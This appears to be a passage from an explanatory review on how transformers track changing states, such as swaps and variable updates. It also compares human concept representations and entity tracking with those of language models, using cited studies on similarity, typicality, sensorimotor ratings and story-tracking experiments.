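A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a chain of changes that each depend on the last can need more layers than the model has. The associative algorithm needs only one more layer each time the number of permutations doubles, but the number of layers it needs still grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

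The difficulty depends on the type of change. With three objects, a fixed number of layers is enough for a sequence of any length, because the model can count certain kinds of moves instead of following their order. If a widely held but unproven conjecture about computation is true, no transformer of fixed depth can handle every length with five or more objects.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides changes into four levels, using assignments to variables in a program as examples. It tested several Gemini, Claude and GPT models on each level:

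| Kind of change | Example | Results for these models |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | Good |
| Replace a value with a stated one | x = 4, later x = 2 | Good |
| Change a value using its current value | x = x + 5 | Much worse on longer sequences |
| Exchange or copy variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Much worse on longer sequences, near zero on the hardest problems |

Operations that name their objects belong mostly to the second level, since "Move the apple to Box 1" gives the apple's new location regardless of the old one. Swapping the contents of boxes belongs to the fourth level. A model's success on the standard box task is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a long series of swaps.

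The theoretical limits depend on how precisely a model stores its numbers. One standard mathematical description of a transformer with fixed precision can handle only the first level in texts of every length. An idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with text length can handle the first three levels, but not the fourth if the conjecture is true. Some recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, can in theory handle all four.

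A network may also fail to learn a solution that it could represent, so in ordinary use, what a model has learned may limit it long before its depth does. When the researchers trained transformers directly on these problems, the models did not generalize to much longer sequences even on the first level, and they did not learn the fourth level even at the lengths they were trained on. Recurrent models generalized fully on the first three levels and to a limited degree on the fourth. Most of Li, Guo and Andreas's permutation models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly.

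### Why writing out the steps helps

A model that writes out its reasoning can get around the limit on depth, because it makes another pass through all its layers for every token it adds. In the example with ABC, it could write "BAC" after the first swap, "BCA" after the second, and so on. Each line requires only one change to the line before. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that written steps relax the limit, though they make the text longer.

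Their own results suggest another reason for writing down the current contents at regular intervals. In CodeLlama-13B, the information at the box number about what had been removed from that box became harder to read as the number of operations grew. With regular updates, the model would have to rely on such information only over short stretches of text.

Writing out each step also lets the model look up the current state of each box in its own text. Once it has written "Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple", it can use the same mechanisms that bind objects to boxes in an unchanging list. Its vectors then need to hold only enough to read that record and make the next change. The model still has to find the latest of several similar records, and if it writes down a wrong state, later steps will start from the error.

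## Human concepts and entity tracking compared with those of models

The five tests of a stable entity representation use people as the standard. Linguists and psychologists have several theories of how people keep track of entities and store what they know about them. The evidence does not fully support any of these theories, and experiments that compare people with language models rarely test them directly. Most compare the answers that people and models give, or how similar concepts are to each other in people and in models.

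### What theories of human cognition propose

Linguists use the term discourse referent for something a text introduces and can refer to again. Lauri Karttunen, who introduced the term, observed that a noun phrase does not always create one. "Alice has a cat. It is asleep" makes sense, but "Alice doesn't have a cat. It is asleep" does not, because "it" has nothing to refer to. Irene Heim compared a listener's understanding to a file of cards. "A cat" adds a new card, while "the cat" or "it" adds information to an existing one. Hans Kamp independently developed a similar theory, which represents a text as a set of referents and the conditions they satisfy.

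The evidence for these theories comes mostly from people's judgements about what sentences mean and which ones make sense. It shows that people distinguish between the entities in a text, but not that the brain has anything like a separate card for each.

Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman proposed something similar for vision, called an object file. It is a temporary record that collects the features of a visible object and stays with it as it moves or changes. If something in the sky looks like a bird and then like a plane, the viewer updates one file instead of opening another. In experiments with Brian Gibbs, they briefly showed letters inside shapes, removed the letters and moved the shapes. People named the next letter faster if it had appeared earlier in the same shape than in a different one. The experiments showed that some information stays with a moving object. The object file is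 a theory about how the mind does this, and applying it to characters in a story extends it beyond vision.

In the hub-and-spoke account of long-term knowledge, the spokes are brain areas that deal with sights, sounds, actions and words, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes connects them. The main evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, a disease that damages these lobes. They gradually lose their knowledge of concepts, and the loss appears in tests that use words, pictures or sounds. This is good evidence that the area contributes to many kinds of knowledge, but researchers still disagree about whether a single hub makes all the connections. The theory doesn't require concept cells, because a hub could represent each concept across many neurons.

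### Concepts derived from descriptions

If a model had something like a hub, different descriptions of a thing should produce nearly the same representation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for such representations in Llama 3 70B. They showed it examples of descriptions paired with words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. They took the vector from the second-to-last layer, just before the model wrote its answer, as the model's representation of the concept.

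The concepts came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. With 24 examples in the prompt, the model gave the right word 89% of the time, and 83% of the time for new descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote. Shuffling all the words in a description only reduced accuracy to 78%, so the model can often identify a concept without the grammar.

The researchers then compared the vectors with human judgements. SimLex-999 contains people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, rather than how closely they are associated. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are associated but not very similar. In a second test, people had picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. For the model, the odd one out was the concept outside the pair with the most similar vectors. A third test assigned each object to the category with the nearest average vector.

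| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText (one vector per word) | Vectors for dictionary senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, rank correlation with people's ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out, agreement with people's choices | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Category, agreement with human labels | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The odd-one-out test used more than 450,000 human judgements. Guessing would match 33.3% of them, and even a perfect method could match only about 67.7%, because people often disagree about these choices. Llama's score is about 56% of the way from the first figure to the second. The SimLex score can be compared only with that of the older vectors, not with a human ceiling.

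Another test concerned ratings of particular features, such as the speed or size of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The median correlation between two halves of the human data was 0.95.

Some of Llama's advantage over the older vectors may come from the definitions in its prompts, since FastText was given only the words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also chose, for each set of vectors, the similarity measure that best fitted the human ratings, so the comparison is fair but the absolute scores may be slightly too high.

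The model disagreed with people most when their choices depended on colour, followed by texture and shape. The people had seen pictures of the objects, whereas the model had only descriptions, which may not have mentioned these features.

### Coherence across tasks

The similarities between Llama's concepts hardly depended on which examples were in the prompt. Similarities from a prompt with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with those from a prompt with 120. But all of these prompts used the same task, and a stable concept should also stay the same across tasks.

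In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to measure 30 concepts, half of them tools and the rest reptiles and amphibians. The first task was to list features of each concept and check which features applied to which concepts. The second was to choose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The last was to rate the similarity of two concepts from 1 to 7.

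The researchers turned the results of each task into a map with similar concepts close together. They then rotated and scaled the maps to fit each other as well as possible and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances the other explained:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices between words | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
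| Choices between words and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

The human results are striking because the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, while the other data came from English speakers in the United States. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a common conceptual core across different tasks, as in the hub-and-spoke account, and that GPT-3 may lack one.

But GPT-3's worst results all involve its ratings from 1 to 7. The map based on its feature lists explained 78 to 89% of the variation in the human maps, whereas the one based on its ratings explained only 14 to 51%. GPT-3 may have been bad at expressing similarity as a number. That would be a difference from people, but it wouldn't show that the model has a different concept of a lizard for each task.

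When models wrote out their reasoning, their maps became more like people's, but no model came close to human coherence. GPT-3 and the Flan models in the study are much older than current systems. Researchers would need to repeat the same three tasks on newer models to find out whether the difference remains.

### Typicality and compression

People regard some members of a category as more typical than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent these differences, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments. They studied more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The tests required the models' internal vectors, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5.

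They first grouped the vectors automatically and compared the groups with the human categories, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so larger models were not necessarily better.

The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this similarity with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next token.

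These figures are for input vectors. Later layers add a lot to the representation of a word, but the layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality. However, similarity to the word "bird" may be a poor measure of what the model represents about robins. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama about one feature at a time, its vectors reflected fine differences between members of a category. The information may be present in a form that a direct comparison of two word vectors misses.

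Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, the category reduces eight possibilities to four, so I is 1 bit. With every item in its own category, I is 3 bits. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β, which is set to 1, determines how much D counts. A low L means that a few tight groups cover all the items.

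Groups formed from the models' vectors always had a lower L than the human categories. But k-means, which formed these groups, works by minimising D, and people did not choose categories such as "furniture" to minimise distances between vectors. The automatic groups would therefore have an advantage even if a model's vectors reflected human concepts well. The typicality results are better evidence of a difference, although they also depend on how the researchers read the vectors.

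### Sensory and motor features

Llama's difficulty with colour fits a broader pattern. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, using almost the same instructions that people had received in two earlier surveys. One survey, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), asked 3,500 people how strongly they experience concepts through six senses, including interoception (the perception of sensations inside the body), and through actions with five parts of the body. The other survey covered seven broader features, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine.

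People differ in their ratings, so the researchers asked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person would. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Training input | General features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
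| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's advantage. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with people's ratings of how visual a concept is rose from 0.27 in GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to improve more on features that were more closely related to vision (correlation of 0.77). But OpenAI has published little about the other differences between these models. Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short of human agreement on every sensory feature, so training on images is not enough to reach that level.

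Some of the gap may come from how models use the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of sensory and motor features. Since this training gave the models no experience of touching or tasting things, it may have helped them express information they already had or taught them how people tend to rate words.

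Newer models still differ from people on some tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, using 21 frontier and open models, and found a large and consistent difference between the models and people. It also found evidence that Gemma models have internal features related to bodily, emotional or social experience, so, as with typicality, a model may represent more than its answers suggest.

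These differences are weak evidence about whether models have stable entities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that people blind from birth differed markedly from sighted people in their knowledge of colour, but someone can lack this knowledge and still remember which cup belongs to Alice.

### Tracking objects in stories

The concept experiments are about kinds of things, so they cannot show how well people or models keep track of a particular object as it moves. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested this with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key into a basket, where she notices a photo. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The question is where one of the objects is at the end.

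The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. The researchers tested models on all five levels but people only on the first four, because a pilot study had shown the fourth was already demanding. In the explicit task, people and models named the location. In the implicit task, people chose between two answers. For models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, in which the character later picks up the object from either the right or the wrong place.

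The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For each task, they excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one.

| Human accuracy | Explicit task | Implicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest stories | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Most complex stories that people read | 65.0% | 76.0% |
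| All stories | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Complex stories were also longer, so people might have done worse on them because more time had passed since they read about the object. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about objects from different points in the stories. How recently an object had appeared did not significantly affect performance, but complexity still did. They conclude that the stories are hard for people because of the number of objects and places to keep track of.

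On the implicit task, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters was already about as accurate as people. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5%, close to guessing, at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. Like people, the Pythia and OLMo 2 base models did worse on more complex stories. The drop shrank as models grew, from 18 percentage points in OLMo 2 1B to 7 in OLMo 2 13B. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of complexity on both tasks.

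Replacing familiar objects with invented words, such as "rint" for "ring", or with unlikely things, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. The models therefore weren't relying only on which objects, such as keys, are usually found in boxes.

Further training to follow instructions raised the explicit scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52 points but did not improve their implicit scores. In the 1B version, the implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. This training seems to have helped the models state where an object is, without making them better at tracking it. A model can therefore do poorly on a direct question even when it has the ability being tested, which is another reason for caution about GPT-3's poor similarity ratings.

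The largest models outscored people, which is less surprising given that a model can attend to every word of the story while it answers, whereas people had a time limit and probably had to rely on memory. The stories also allow much the same shortcut as the box task, because the last sentence about an object always gives its location.

### Whether similar results mean similar mechanisms

Two systems can give the same answers in different ways. Suppose a text describes a key being moved from a basket to a box, and then asks where the key is. A reader who pictures the room will answer "box", as will a program that finds the last sentence containing "key" and a model that works out the location only when the question comes. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their results cannot identify the algorithm behind a model's answers.

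Similarity comparisons have the same weakness. Suppose people rate the distance between a cat and a dog as 1, a cat and a hammer as 8, and a dog and a hammer as 9, while a model's distances for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. A printed table of the human distances would also score 1, even though a table has no concepts. The score measures whether two systems arrange things alike, but not how they produce the arrangement or what they use it for.

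Brain data have the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used Llama's vectors to predict the brain activity of three people who looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. They fitted a separate set of linear weights for each small region of the brain. The predictions worked in many visual areas, particularly those that respond to categories such as faces and places. Much like training a probe, this shows that the vectors contain information related to the brain activity, but not that the brain and the model compute it in the same way.

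Models may also match human similarity ratings for a simpler reason. People write about the world they see and touch, so a model can learn from their text that lemons are like limes without ever seeing either. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models exploit human experience in this way without having any of their own. This does not rule out human-like mechanisms, but it makes a match in similarity ratings weak evidence for them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may not use the representations they found when it writes ordinary text.

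Human mechanisms are also only partly known, so it is often unclear what a model would have to match. Psychologists still disagree about whether people judge category membership by comparing an item with an average member or with remembered examples. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on Llama's vectors, and both worked well (91% and 87% accuracy), so success at categorisation does not favour either theory. People also recall associations more easily in one direction than the other, and may not track everything in a story. Research cited by Drożdż and Heilbron suggests that readers often settle for a "good-enough" understanding instead of a complete one, so a model that doesn't track every box may be more like a person than the theories suggest.

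This uncertainty makes it harder to say that models work differently from people, but it isn't evidence that they work the same way. Some findings about people are specific enough to suggest better tests. In semantic dementia, damage to one brain area affects knowledge of a concept across many tasks. Researchers could run a comparable experiment on a model by disabling one component and checking whether the model loses the same concept in feature lists, similarity judgements and factual questions, and under each of the concept's names. To study entity tracking, they could compare the mistakes that people and models make on the same stories, because two systems with equal accuracy may make different mistakes.
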